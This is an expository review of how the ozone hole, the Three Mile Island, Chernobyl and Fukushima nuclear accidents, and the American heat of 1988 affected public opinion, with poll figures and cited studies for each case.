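Britain had almost caught up with the United States in aerosol use by the late 1970s, while the Scandinavian countries cut back about as much as the Americans did. The timing fits the ozone warning better in Canada and Norway, where use grew until 1974 and then fell, than in Switzerland, where the decline began in 1972. These counts include all aerosols, even those without CFCs, and Roberts had to estimate some of the figures from patchy trade data.

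The evidence was the same in Britain and America, so it cannot by itself explain the large contrast between them. In *International Regime Formation*, a thesis on the ozone and climate negotiations, Rowlands argues that American environmental groups explained the link between spray cans and skin cancer to the public, while European groups were less active before 1987. Some European officials thought that American policy rested on emotion and scaremongering. In 1978 the British magazine *New Scientist* ran an article headlined "Ozone Passion Cooled by the Breath of Sweet Reason".

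Industry was also closer to government in Europe. Richard Benedick, who led the American side in the later treaty talks, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that he had come across an official European Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. The Community adopted a voluntary limit on CFC production in 1979. Resources' *Spray cans and ozone depletion* noted that only some European nations had followed the American ban.

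The scientific message reached the public through what Kasperson and colleagues call "stations", which differed between countries and strengthened the message in the United States but weakened it in Britain. By 1985, ten years of science had persuaded some countries much more than others.

### What the hole changed for the public

In March 1985, twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which provided for research and monitoring but put no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. By Benedick's account, they had hesitated to publish a result so hard to believe. Satellite data had not revealed the drop because the software automatically rejected readings so far below what the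 models predicted.

The discovery of the ozone hole was less sudden than people tend to remember. Farman and his colleagues published in *Nature*, which mainly scientists read, and Grundmann dates the phrase "ozone hole" to 1986. Until then, the usual image of the ozone layer was a fabric slowly wearing thin. Expeditions in 1986 and 1987 confirmed the losses and looked for their cause, which remained in dispute until 1988. A survey researcher would therefore struggle to choose a single date for comparing opinion before and after the discovery.

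Satellite images helped television cover ozone depletion. According to Rowlands, broadcasters could explain the whole problem with a spray can, a map of Antarctica with a crater over it, and a person with skin cancer. He considers the 1985 discovery of the ozone hole crucial to this kind of coverage.

Polls from around the time of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that first limited CFCs, do not show widespread public alarm about ozone. Decima Research's *Report to Environment Canada on Nation-Wide Survey on Attitudes Toward Environmental Issues* (1987) covers interviews with 1,000 Canadians about two weeks before governments signed the treaty. Asked for their first thought about the environment, 30% mentioned air or water pollution and 12% mentioned acid rain. Ozone did not have its own category, though some of the 9% who mentioned an ecological threat may have had it in mind. In an American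 poll a few months later, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of the respondents expressed serious concern.

Dialogue Earth concludes from the American poll and the thin press coverage that public opinion did little to drive action on ozone. But the press count leaves out 1974 to 1976, when American consumers changed what they bought. The polls also measure salience and worry rather than belief. Someone who accepted the theory in 1975 and stopped buying spray cans might well have named a different problem in 1987 because they felt they had already done their part.

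Gallup's figures are more useful, but they start four years after the Antarctic report. Carlson's *Scientists Deliver Serious Warning About Effects of Global Warming* lists them in full. In May 1989, 51% of Americans worried "a great deal" about damage to the ozone layer, ranking it seventh of the ten environmental problems listed. The share was 43% in 1990, 49% in 1991, 33% in 1997 and 49% in 2000. Worry about air pollution also fell and recovered over the same years, from 63% in 1989 to 42% in 1997 and 59% in 2000, so these swings probably have more to do with general worry about the environment than with ozone. Gallup (2000) suggested that environmental worry was unusually high in 1989 partly because of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill that March.

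About half of Americans were very worried about ozone four years after the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, and again in 2000. Without a survey from before 1985, we can't tell from these results whether the discovery caused a temporary rise in concern, a lasting one or no change.

### Did the negotiators ignore it?

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, only two and a half years after failing in Vienna to agree on any limits. Many accounts credit the hole for the change. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, for example, says the hole's discovery spurred countries on.

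Benedick disagrees. He told the Senate that most scientists at the time regarded the hole as an anomaly, since it did not fit the models of ozone depletion and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The negotiators therefore argued from theory, and he describes the treaty as preventive action rather than a response to harm.

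Benedick attended the negotiations, so he is the best witness to what the delegates argued about. But he also had reason to be proud of a treaty agreed before there was proof, and he concedes that the hole was alarming. Delegates could have left the hole out of their scientific arguments and still felt that it made failure riskier, or that voters at home expected them to act.

Some scholars give the ozone hole an indirect role. Grundmann writes that it focused policymakers' attention, especially because it was so unexpected. Peter Morrisette's *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* (1989) traces the treaty to public concern about skin cancer and the hole, developing science, and the prospect of substitutes for CFCs. A UN official told Rowlands that environmental groups might have played a more important part without the hole.

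However, several other things had changed since the early 1980s, and any of them could have led to a treaty. CFC production was growing again by several percent a year, which an account in a National Academies volume gives as one of the main reasons for renewed interest in controls. An international group of about 150 scientists had written a nearly 1,100-page assessment of the ozone layer. American producers, who already faced a domestic ban on CFCs in spray cans, complained that their European competitors had an unfair advantage, and in 1986 they began to reconsider their opposition to international limits.

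CFC producers also had an alternative product to sell. DuPont, the largest producer, had identified a leading substitute in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses*, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, but many people thought regulation was impossible without the promise of substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that DuPont and the British firm ICI helped shape their governments' negotiating positions.

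Grundmann, who cites both Edward Parson's history and Litfin's, traces the treaty's origins even earlier. In his account, American consumers and the spray-can ban of the 1970s created the commercial grievance that later led US industry to favor a global agreement. If so, the public's main contribution to the Montreal Protocol came before the ozone hole was discovered.

Each of these explanations fits the dates, and one treaty is not enough evidence to separate them cleanly. The ozone hole probably made an agreement easier to reach, but too much was already under way to say that it caused the treaty.

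### How an explained hole tightened the treaty

The case for the ozone hole's influence is much stronger after September 1987. While diplomats were settling the final text of the Montreal Protocol, an expedition was measuring the Antarctic stratosphere from aircraft. About two weeks after the protocol was signed, the expedition announced that it had found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986.

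Benedick says this report implicated CFCs "beyond dispute". Grundmann, citing Litfin, says it established a consensus about the decline but not about its causes. They may disagree partly because they have different regions in mind. In a later account, Benedick refers to proof that CFCs were responsible for the Antarctic hole, and the cause there could have been settled while the cause of the smaller losses farther north was still open to argument.

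Experts were most alarmed that their models had predicted neither the hole nor the northern losses. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion without any visible effect on ozone. Once it passed about 2 parts per billion, the springtime ozone collapsed. The decades without visible ozone loss had therefore been much weaker evidence of safety than they appeared. Scientists now calculated that the hole would be permanent even if chlorine rose no further than its 1988 level of about 3 parts per billion.

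According to Rowlands, DuPont, ICI and the other large producers endorsed regulation in 1988. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs entirely by 2000; the original treaty had only required them to halve production. Later revisions extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. Benedick, who plays down the hole's role in the original treaty, says that the original CFCs disappeared faster than any negotiator at Montreal could have imagined.

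European consumers also changed in this period. Friends of the Earth launched a boycott of CFC aerosols in Britain in 1988, and the European consumers' federation threatened its own. Both houses of Parliament criticized the British government's position that summer. According to figures Rowlands cites, the share of British consumers who had chosen one product over another for environmental reasons rose from 19% in 1988 to 50% in 1990. These figures cover all kinds of products, not just aerosols. Rowlands also cautions that his method can show public pressure and international agreement rising together, but not that one caused the other.

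The British boycott came after scientists had linked the hole to CFCs and campaigners had told people which spray cans to avoid. If the image of a hole had been enough to persuade the British, they should have reacted in 1985 or 1986. In Britain's case, then, the event and the slow evidence are hard to treat as rivals. The hole raised an urgent question, and it took three years of ordinary research to connect the answer to products people used at home.

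### A shield that people could picture

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar asked why the ozone hole captured the public's imagination when climate change, at the time, did not. He argues in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) that most people have little reason to learn difficult science, so an issue has to connect with ideas they already have. The ozone threat did, because anyone who had seen science fiction understood a shield that keeps out deadly rays, and a hole meant the shield was failing. This made it what Ungar calls a "hot crisis", a danger that feels immediate and concrete and gives people something to talk about and do. Rowlands noticed a similar parallel with President Reagan's "Star Wars" program, which promised Americans a shield against nuclear missiles.

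Gallup's figures are consistent with this comparison. In 1989, 51% of Americans worried a great deal about ozone and 35% about global warming, and ozone was still ahead by nine points in 2000. But the image of ozone as a shield predates the discovery of the hole. In January 1975, an *Environmental Law Reporter* article already described a layer that "shields the earth" from a major cause of skin cancer, and Americans changed what they bought because of that description. Ungar may well be right about simple images, but the argument explains the reaction of 1975 about as well as the one after 1985, when the hole made an existing image more dramatic.

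The picture also misled people. Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, reports that eight in ten Spaniards think the hole is the key physical cause of climate change. In the version he describes in the magazine Mètode, pollution opens a hole, more of the sun's radiation gets in, and the planet heats up. Some people instead think that climate change causes the hole.

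Scientists have never supported either version, but CFCs are greenhouse gases that warm the planet directly, whatever they do to ozone, and this might add to the confusion. The mistake does not seem to have come straight from the news. According to teaching material from the Open University, people often pick the ozone hole from a list of possible causes of climate change, even though media coverage did not make that claim. The material suggests that they choose whatever sounds like an environmental problem. Even Carlson, writing for Gallup, described global warming as partly a result of damage to the ozone layer.

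These people are right that the ozone layer was in danger and that human activity was responsible. If a poll asked only whether they were worried, their answers would look like a success for science communication. But their picture of the danger could lead them to the wrong remedy, such as giving up spray cans to stop the climate from warming. In the United States, those cans have not contained CFCs since 1978. According to Healthcare Packaging's *A fresh take on aerosols*, a packaging consultant complained in 2004 that many American customers still thought they did and felt guilty about buying them.

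## Did Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima turn the public against nuclear power?

Nuclear accidents are a cleaner test of the effect of sudden events than the ozone hole, because each has a definite date and pollsters were often already asking about nuclear power when it happened. Support fell after Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) in most of the countries with polls, but the size and duration of the drop varied widely. A year after Chernobyl, West Germans were still far more hostile to nuclear power than before the accident. In Britain, opposition fell after Fukushima. In 2025, about six in ten Americans favored nuclear power, close to the highest share Gallup has recorded.

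### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania overheated and part of its core melted. The accident had no apparent effect on anyone's health, but nearly every American heard about it. In one early national poll, 41% said it had left them "deeply disturbed", and 12% were extremely worried about their own or their family's safety.

The pollster Louis Harris had been asking Americans for years whether they favored building more nuclear plants. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points, according to a review in Resources of more than forty polls. Shortly afterwards they led by one point. The lead grew back to 19 points by August, but opponents moved ahead in two polls in October and November, around the time that a presidential commission published its report on the accident. By January 1980,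 supporters led again by 12 points. The second dip suggests that renewed news coverage was enough to bring some of the reaction back, although the commission's findings may also have persuaded people.

Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981), in *Nuclear Power and the Public*, screened about 230 American surveys and followed two of the longest series, from the polling firms Harris and Cambridge Reports, until mid-1981. Both firms asked about building more nuclear plants.

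| Pollster | Answer | Average before the accident | Average after it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | Favor | 56.5% | 49.1% | −7.4 |
| Harris | Oppose | 26.2% | 41.8% | +15.6 |
| Harris | Unsure | 17.3% | 9.3% | −8.1 |
| Cambridge | Favor | 51.3% | 44.7% | −6.6 |
| Cambridge | Oppose | 29.8% | 39.6% | +9.7 |
| Cambridge | Unsure | 19.2% | 15.9% | −3.3 |

These later averages include the weeks of greatest alarm, so they combine a temporary spike with any lasting change. Some of the change lasted. In the Cambridge polls, support reached 49% in September 1980, close to the 50% recorded just before the accident, but then slipped again. Opposition did not return to its earlier level in the two years that followed.

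Opposition rose by more than support fell because fewer people were undecided. In the Harris polls, the drop in undecided answers was about half as large as the rise in opposition. The polls don't show which people changed their minds, but the accident may have led undecided people to take a side about as often as it turned supporters into opponents.

Women's opinions changed much more than men's. Two years later, men had almost returned to their earlier views, but women had not. The general preference for building more plants therefore depended on strong support from men, because only a minority of women were in favor.

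Beliefs about safety hardly changed after Three Mile Island. In October 1978 and again the week after the accident, Harris asked people how safe nuclear plants were. The share who called them "not so safe" rose from 28% to 30%. The share who called them "very safe" fell by five points, but the share who chose "somewhat safe" rose by more, so the total who considered them safe rose from 64% to 67%. Over the same period, supporters of building more plants lost almost all of their lead over opponents.

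One explanation is that the accident made people think about a danger they already believed in, which would change their support for nuclear policy without changing their beliefs about risk. But the safety question allowed only three answers, so it could have missed a change in belief. Someone who doubled their estimate of the risk of a meltdown could still have called the plants "somewhat safe" both times. Depending on the wording, between 50% and 75% of people rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence, and about half of people in the Washington, D.C., area thought a much worse accident was at least somewhat likely. Pollsters had no earlier answers to compare with these, so we can't tell whether the accident changed those beliefs.

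The wording of a poll question could affect the answers more than the accident did. Resources compared twelve questions that linked new plants to safety and found that opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the question offered. Between 67% and 75% supported a temporary halt until the safety questions were answered, but only 21% to 26% objected to new licenses if the government insisted on better standards. No more than 20% wanted to close every plant permanently. In 1980, voters in Maine, Missouri and South Dakota rejected ballot measures that would have greatly restricted nuclear power, while Oregon's voters approved one.

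It is less clear whether Americans had started to turn against nuclear power before the accident. Resources argued that they had, because in Harris's polls supporters had outnumbered opponents by three to one some years earlier but by only two to one in October 1978. Rankin and colleagues found that national support had been fairly steady since 1975. The two reviews agree that, since the early 1970s, Americans had been growing less willing to accept plants near their homes. In October 1978, Harris found that 56% opposed a plant in their own community and 35% favored one. CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question soon after Three Mile Island and found virtually no change.

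Researchers have given two accounts of how nuclear accidents affect public opinion. Poortinga, in *Nuclear Accidents and Public Opinion*, credits De Boer and Catsburg (1988) with the idea of a rebound, in which opinion quickly returns to normal after an accident. Other researchers think accidents change opinion for the long term. On the American figures to 1981, both accounts are partly right, because most of the lost support came back but some of the new opposition stayed.

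### Chernobyl in the Netherlands

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (Verplanken, 1989) reports on a survey of Dutch attitudes to nuclear power that began two months before the accident and was repeated with the same people one, six and nineteen months after it. The survey is some of the best evidence on public reaction to any nuclear accident, because it measured beliefs as well as attitudes and followed individuals for long enough to see whether their first reactions lasted.

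One month after Chernobyl, the Dutch participants were more hostile to nuclear power than before. Five months later their hostility had eased, but by the end of 1987 it was higher than in any earlier interview. If the study had stopped after six months, the rise in hostility would have looked clearly temporary.

After the accident, participants judged a catastrophe at a Dutch nuclear plant far more likely than before, and their estimates rose steadily until the end of 1987. Attitudes recovered for a while despite these higher estimates. Participants' views of the benefits of nuclear power did not change at first, but over time they came to think the benefits less likely.

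The continued rise is hard to explain by the accident alone, because estimates should then have risen at once and later declined. The participants may have kept learning about Chernobyl, such as why the reactor failed or how far the contamination had spread. The accident may also have started a public argument that kept changing minds after the news coverage faded. Over the same period, the participants' attitudes to nuclear power became more closely related to their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, which fits a debate that was increasingly about safety. But other events in 1986 and 1987 could also have contributed.

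The Dutch results and those of McDaniels, whose American participants rated nuclear power as less severe after Chernobyl, can both be true because the studies measured different things. Severity in McDaniels meant how certain a mishap was to kill people, while the Dutch participants judged how likely a catastrophe was. A person could reasonably decide that accidents are more common and less deadly than they had thought.

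Verplanken also found only a weak relationship between how far people's attitudes had changed and how far they said they had changed. People are therefore poor at judging how much their own views have changed, which matters for any study that relies on memory, including the Bayesian test of American beliefs about Chernobyl and the largest poll on Fukushima.

### Why Chernobyl had lasting effects in some countries

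In other countries, pollsters interviewed different people in each poll. In *Public responses to Chernobyl*, Renn collected their results about a year after the accident. In West Germany, 52% favored the country's nuclear program in 1982 and 46% opposed it. Shortly after Chernobyl, 29% were in favor and 69% opposed. Support then recovered by nearly ten points, but a year after the accident it was still well below its 1982 level. The first two polls were four years apart, so some of the decline may have come before Chernobyl.

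In March 1986, 34% of British respondents wanted more nuclear power, and 53% wanted either to build no more stations or to close the existing ones. In May, after the Chernobyl accident, the figures were 18% and 75%. Because the surveys were only two months apart, the accident is by far the most likely cause of the change.

Opposition in the United States rose by about five points to 49%, the highest pollsters had recorded there, although hardly any fallout reached the country. About 70% of Americans thought a similar accident could happen at home.

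Renn argued that the length of the reaction depended on how badly the fallout had affected a country and how many people had been undecided beforehand. Someone already committed to a favorable view of nuclear power can explain an accident away, which Renn compared to an inoculation, but an undecided person may take the accident as a reason to choose a side.

Europe's response to Three Mile Island fits this second condition. In West Germany, France, Britain and most of Scandinavia, opposition rose but returned to its earlier level within a year. German support even rose above its level before the accident, which Renn attributes to the energy crisis that followed the Iranian revolution. In Spain and Italy, where many people had been undecided, opinion became more skeptical and stayed that way for years.

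After Chernobyl, concern was much greater in West Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Italy, which received more fallout, than in France, Spain or Ireland. Greece received relatively little, but many people there were undecided and opinion changed dramatically. Renn expected the changes to last in central and parts of southern Europe and to fade in Britain, France, Spain, Ireland and the United States. Renn's theory is plausible, but he developed it with these countries in mind, so their results are not an independent test of it.

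People were also reacting to the confusing and contradictory advice their governments gave them. Shops in France and Switzerland sold milk that German authorities would have banned, and milk on sale in Bavaria would have been illegal in the neighboring state of Hesse. In Renn's view, people directed some of their anger about this at nuclear power. A national survey in West Germany found that only 15% felt sure the fallout would harm their own health, but more than 70% favored banning nuclear power or at least freezing it, including many who saw no threat to themselves. Their support must have come partly from something other than fear of the fallout, such as worry about German reactors or distrust of the authorities. One in four Germans thought a Soviet reactor like Chernobyl's was no more likely to have an accident than the average German one.

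People also interpreted Chernobyl in line with what they already thought. According to Poortinga's summary of work by Eiser and colleagues (1989), supporters of nuclear power were less likely to change their attitudes and tended to see Chernobyl as an isolated event or blame special conditions. Opponents became even more hostile because they took it as proof that the technology was inherently unsafe. Resources had described a similar split after Three Mile Island. Optimists could point out that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while pessimists thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

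This could be rational, since people could reasonably disagree about how relevant a Soviet accident was to Western reactors. But the same evidence should make two groups more confident in opposite views only if they disagree about what it implies. If opponents become more opposed and supporters don't change their views, a poll that reports only the average attitude shows a modest shift against nuclear power even though nobody has changed sides.

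### Fukushima in forty-one countries

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and several reactor cores melted down. Ten days later, the polling network WIN-Gallup International began a survey that eventually covered 47 countries. The network asked people whether they favored nuclear energy and whether they had favored it before the earthquake.

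Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analyzed the answers of 23,331 people in 41 of these countries. They left out Japan because it alone had experienced the accident directly. Support for nuclear power fell from 51% to 46.5%. It fell by 14 points in China, 12 in South Korea and one in Colombia, and did not fall in Spain.

Most of the countries had no recent poll from before the accident, so respondents had to recall their earlier opinions. People usually underestimate how much their opinions have changed, but Latré and colleagues think overestimation is more likely here, because interviewers asked about the accident first and respondents had seen weeks of frightening news. Verplanken also found only a weak link between reported and actual change, which is another reason for caution. Even if the average is right, 4.5 points is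 a small change after one of the worst nuclear accidents in history.

Researchers have also used this poll to study why some countries reacted more than others, and their answers conflict. Kim and colleagues (2013) concluded that support fell more in countries that were farther from Japan, had less press freedom, or got a smaller share of their energy from nuclear power. Latré and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with a model that treats respondents as grouped within countries. This matters because each country provides only one data point on distance from Japan, however many of its citizens take part. They found that support fell more in countries closer to Japan, and they found no effect of nuclear power's share of the energy supply.

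The new results also depended on a few countries. The effect of distance disappeared when Latré and colleagues left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. Support seemed to fall further in countries that were building new reactors, but that result depended on China and Russia. With only 41 countries, a few unusual ones can create or remove a pattern. The poll is reasonable evidence that support fell slightly almost everywhere, but it is of little use for explaining why support fell more in some countries than in others.

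### What lasted in Switzerland and the United States

A Swiss survey, the Angstbarometer, followed opinion for longer. Each year it asks about 700 people how much they worry about radioactive contamination, on a scale from 1 to 10. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) reports that the average stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 from 2003 to 2010, then rose from 5.1 in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011. That 0.6-point rise is small on a ten-point scale, but larger than the 0.4-point range of the previous eight years. In the subtitle of its 2012 report, the survey's publisher said that the Fukushima effect had almost fizzled out.

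Attitudes to nuclear energy changed more slowly than this worry. Kristiansen and colleagues ran their own surveys in 2012, 2013 and 2014, with a different sample each time. On a scale from 1 (in favor) to 4 (against), the average was 2.9 in the first two years and 2.8 in the third. People also became slightly more likely to say the benefits justified the risks. Their answers about the safety of Swiss plants and the likelihood of an accident also became more favorable, but the changes were too small to rule out chance.

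The Swiss results are consistent with a brief rise in worry and a lasting change in attitudes. But Kristiansen and colleagues did not ask their attitude question before the accident, so the size of any change is unknown. Opinion may have been more favorable before then. In February 2011, a month before the accident, 51.2% of voters in the canton of Bern supported replacing an old nuclear plant with a new one. The Swiss government's later decision to phase out nuclear power may have helped keep opinion at its post-accident level.

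*The impact of accident attention, ideology, and environmentalism on American attitudes* (Besley and Oh, 2014) draws on three surveys of a US panel, taken in early 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later that year, and just after Fukushima. The study tested whether following energy news closely affected people differently depending on their politics and environmental views, as it should if people reason toward conclusions they already like. The second survey provides a recent baseline for Fukushima and allows a comparison with an energy disaster that didn't involve reactors. The last survey came too soon to show whether any change persisted.

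Kristiansen and colleagues cite another American study, by Yeo and colleagues (2014), in which conservatives came to see nuclear power as *less* risky after Fukushima. If so, the accident moved parts of the American public in opposite directions, much as Chernobyl did in Eiser and colleagues' work.

### Why Germany and Britain reacted differently

After Fukushima, Germans held mass demonstrations and their government decided to abandon nuclear power. In Britain, according to Poortinga, any effect on opinion disappeared within months, and opposition then dropped.

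British researchers had predicted the reverse. In 2008, Pidgeon and colleagues argued that British support would change dramatically if a major accident happened anywhere in the world. They thought this support was shallow, because many people disliked nuclear power and accepted it only to limit climate change or secure the energy supply. One member of a 2002 focus group compared choosing between nuclear power and climate change to having to crash into either a truck or a tree. He said the tree might be the better option, but he still didn't want to hit it.

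The reaction to Fukushima suggests that reluctant support for nuclear power can be more stable than it looks. Someone who has always thought nuclear power dangerous, but considers climate change worse, learns little from an accident that confirms the danger. Poortinga suggests that the accident may even have prompted some people to think about what nuclear power was for. Soon afterwards, the environmental writer George Monbiot announced that he was no longer neutral and now supported it. He argued that a huge earthquake and tsunami had hit an old, badly designed plant and, as far as anyone knew, no one had received a lethal dose of radiation.

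British people could also tell themselves that such a tsunami would not happen in Britain. But an official Japanese inquiry concluded in 2012 that the accident was "clearly man-made" and criticized collusion, complacency and poor oversight. Such failures could happen in a country without earthquakes, so people who blamed only the tsunami probably learned too little from the accident.

Germans had more reasons to see Fukushima as relevant to their own country. Poortinga, drawing on work by Wittneben (2012), lists approaching elections, a long history of protest against nuclear weapons and power, an influential Green party, and confidence that renewable energy offered an alternative. Many Germans also thought of Japan as a country much like their own, so the accident suggested to them that perhaps no country could run reactors safely.

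News coverage also differed. In the newspapers they studied, Kepplinger and Lemke found 32 statements in the German press and eight in the British press that Fukushima showed nuclear energy was uncontrollable. German television carried ten such statements and British television none. Latré and colleagues add that much of the German press coverage was about what the accident meant for Germany. Such coverage could have made German readers more hostile to nuclear power, but editors may also have been writing for readers who were already alarmed.

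These differences between the two countries were not permanent. British opinion had moved sharply against nuclear power within weeks of Chernobyl in 1986. By the time of Fukushima in 2011, climate change had given people a new argument for nuclear power. Fallout from Chernobyl had also reached Britain, while Fukushima was on the other side of the world. Two accidents are too few to show how much each difference between them mattered.

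### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Americans' support for nuclear power is now at or near its highest recorded level by several measures. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that in March 2025, 61% favored using it to generate electricity and 35% opposed it. The highest share in favor since Gallup first asked in 1994 was 62%, in 2010. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that 59% wanted more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020.

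Support for nuclear power kept rising into 2026. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 39% in 2021. In the full results (Gallup, 2026), the figure for 2019 was 32%. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42% and 32% in 2022. Pew ran the survey a few weeks into the American conflict with Iran, which had raised gasoline prices and may have increased support for any domestic source of energy.

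The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found even higher support, with 77% in favor of nuclear power and 23% opposed. Those figures include no undecided people, and the report is partly a guide to strengthening support for nuclear power, with tests of persuasive messages. The survey series is useful for tracking the direction of change because it goes back to 1983, when about half of Americans were in favor, but Gallup is a better guide to the present level of support.

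Supporters usually give reasons other than safety. When Pew asked people who favored more plants to explain why in their own words, 40% said that nuclear power was clean or low in carbon and only 13% said that it was safe. Among opponents, safety was the most common reason, at 44%. Bisconti advises campaigners not to open with messages about safety, in case they remind people of the danger. However, ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) reports that concerns about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018. ecoAmerica is an advocacy group, but it has asked about nuclear energy for nine years in a row. Some people may have lost their fear, while others may have decided that it mattered less than clean or affordable electricity.

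### Fading spikes or lasting steps?

If accidents cause only brief spikes in opposition, support should recover fairly soon without any new reason to favor nuclear power. Britain after Fukushima fits this pattern well, as does most of western Europe after Three Mile Island. The Dutch panel does not, because opinion was most hostile nineteen months after Chernobyl. West German opinion and American opposition after Three Mile Island also did not return to their earlier levels during the period covered by the available polls.

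The alternative is that accidents cause lasting drops in support, which worries about energy and climate later reverse. This fits the reasons American supporters now give and the rise in German support during the energy crisis after Three Mile Island. It also allows for people changing their minds about building reactors while still believing they are dangerous. For Republicans, though, climate is an unlikely explanation, and the price and supply of energy are more likely ones. Their support for more nuclear plants has risen by 16 points since 2020, about as much as Democrats' support, but over roughly the same period the share of Republicans who would put fossil fuels ahead of wind and solar doubled to 71%.

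Recent American opinion on nuclear energy has not closely followed the dates of accidents. More Americans favored than opposed it in Gallup's polls from 2004 to 2015, including the years just after Fukushima. A majority opposed it only once, in 2016, five years after the accident. Gallup suggests that cheap gas had made people less concerned about finding other sources of energy, and that high inflation since 2021 may have helped support recover. These explanations are based on timing alone, but they seem more likely than a delayed reaction to Fukushima.

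Opposition to having a nuclear plant nearby rose and fell over a longer period. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Date | Americans opposed to a nuclear plant nearby | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 45% | Renn |
| October 1978 | 56% | Resources |
| 1979 | 60% | Renn |
| May 1986 | 70% | Renn |
| 2001 | 63% | Gallup |
| 2007 | 59% | Gallup |
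| 2026 | 53% | Gallup |

Much of the rise between 1976 and 1979 seems to have come before Three Mile Island, so part of what looks like the effect of the accident was an existing trend. Chernobyl may have caused a sudden increase from 60% to 70%, but the increase could also have been gradual, and there are too few polls from the early 1980s to tell.

Some of the later decline may have come from younger generations replacing older ones. In 2026, Americans aged 18 to 34, all born after Chernobyl, were almost evenly divided about a local plant, while those aged 55 and over opposed one by 59% to 39%. The gap may reflect memories of the accidents or simply a difference between younger and older people. But generational change is much too slow to explain a 16-point rise in support for new plants between 2020 and 2025. Most of that rise must have come from people who changed their minds, and there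 was no major nuclear accident in that period.

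## Do heat waves and other extreme weather change what people believe about climate change?

Major nuclear accidents are so rare that researchers can always argue about whether something else changed people's beliefs, but extreme weather happens somewhere every week, which gives them thousands of cases to compare. They have generally found that heat makes people slightly more likely to believe in climate change or worry about it, and that the effect fades within days or months. The American summer of 1988 looks like an exception, because global warming became front-page news within weeks and continued to get much more attention than it had before.

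### The summer of 1988

According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), 38% of American adults in 1981 said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect, in which carbon dioxide and other gases trap heat in the atmosphere. When a pollster described the problem in 1980, 65% of respondents called it somewhat or very serious, though most would never have brought it up themselves.

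In November 1987 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen warned a Senate committee that major climate changes were certain. Reporters paid little attention. Hansen told Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that a hearing might have more effect in hot weather, so they held the next one in summer. On June 23, 1988, with much of the country in drought and Washington at a record high temperature, Hansen said he was 99% confident that a long-term warming trend was under way, and his testimony made the front pages.

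Hansen told senators that the greenhouse effect would make droughts and heat waves like the current ones much more common, but could not be held responsible for those specific events, according to an Associated Press report from that day (republished 2018). His testimony, as printed by Salem Press, said the effect was already large enough to begin changing the odds of summer heat waves. Some reporters missed the distinction. All summer the media asked whether the greenhouse effect had caused the heat, the fires in Yellowstone and Hurricane Gilbert, and the American Institute of Physics suggests that repeating the question left many people half convinced that it had.

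Five leading newspapers had been running about two articles each per year on climate change, but in 1988 they ran about twenty each. Coverage fell after the summer of 1988 but settled at a much higher level than in the early 1980s.

The effect of the summer of 1988 on public awareness is less clear. In September 1988, 58% of Americans recalled hearing or reading about the greenhouse effect, up from 38% in 1981, and another poll put the figure at 79% in 1989. The American Institute of Physics estimates that about half the public already knew of the problem when the summer began. If that is right, awareness rose by roughly 12 points in the seven years before the summer and 8 points during it, then kept rising after the weather returned to normal. The pollsters asked different questions, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but awareness was probably already rising before Hansen testified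 and rose faster afterwards.

People can know about the greenhouse effect without believing that it is dangerous. In September 1988, 78% of voters called it at least somewhat serious, 13 points more than in 1980, but the 1980 poll described the problem differently and surveyed all adults rather than only voters. Nobody seems to have asked the same question about belief just before and just after the hearing.

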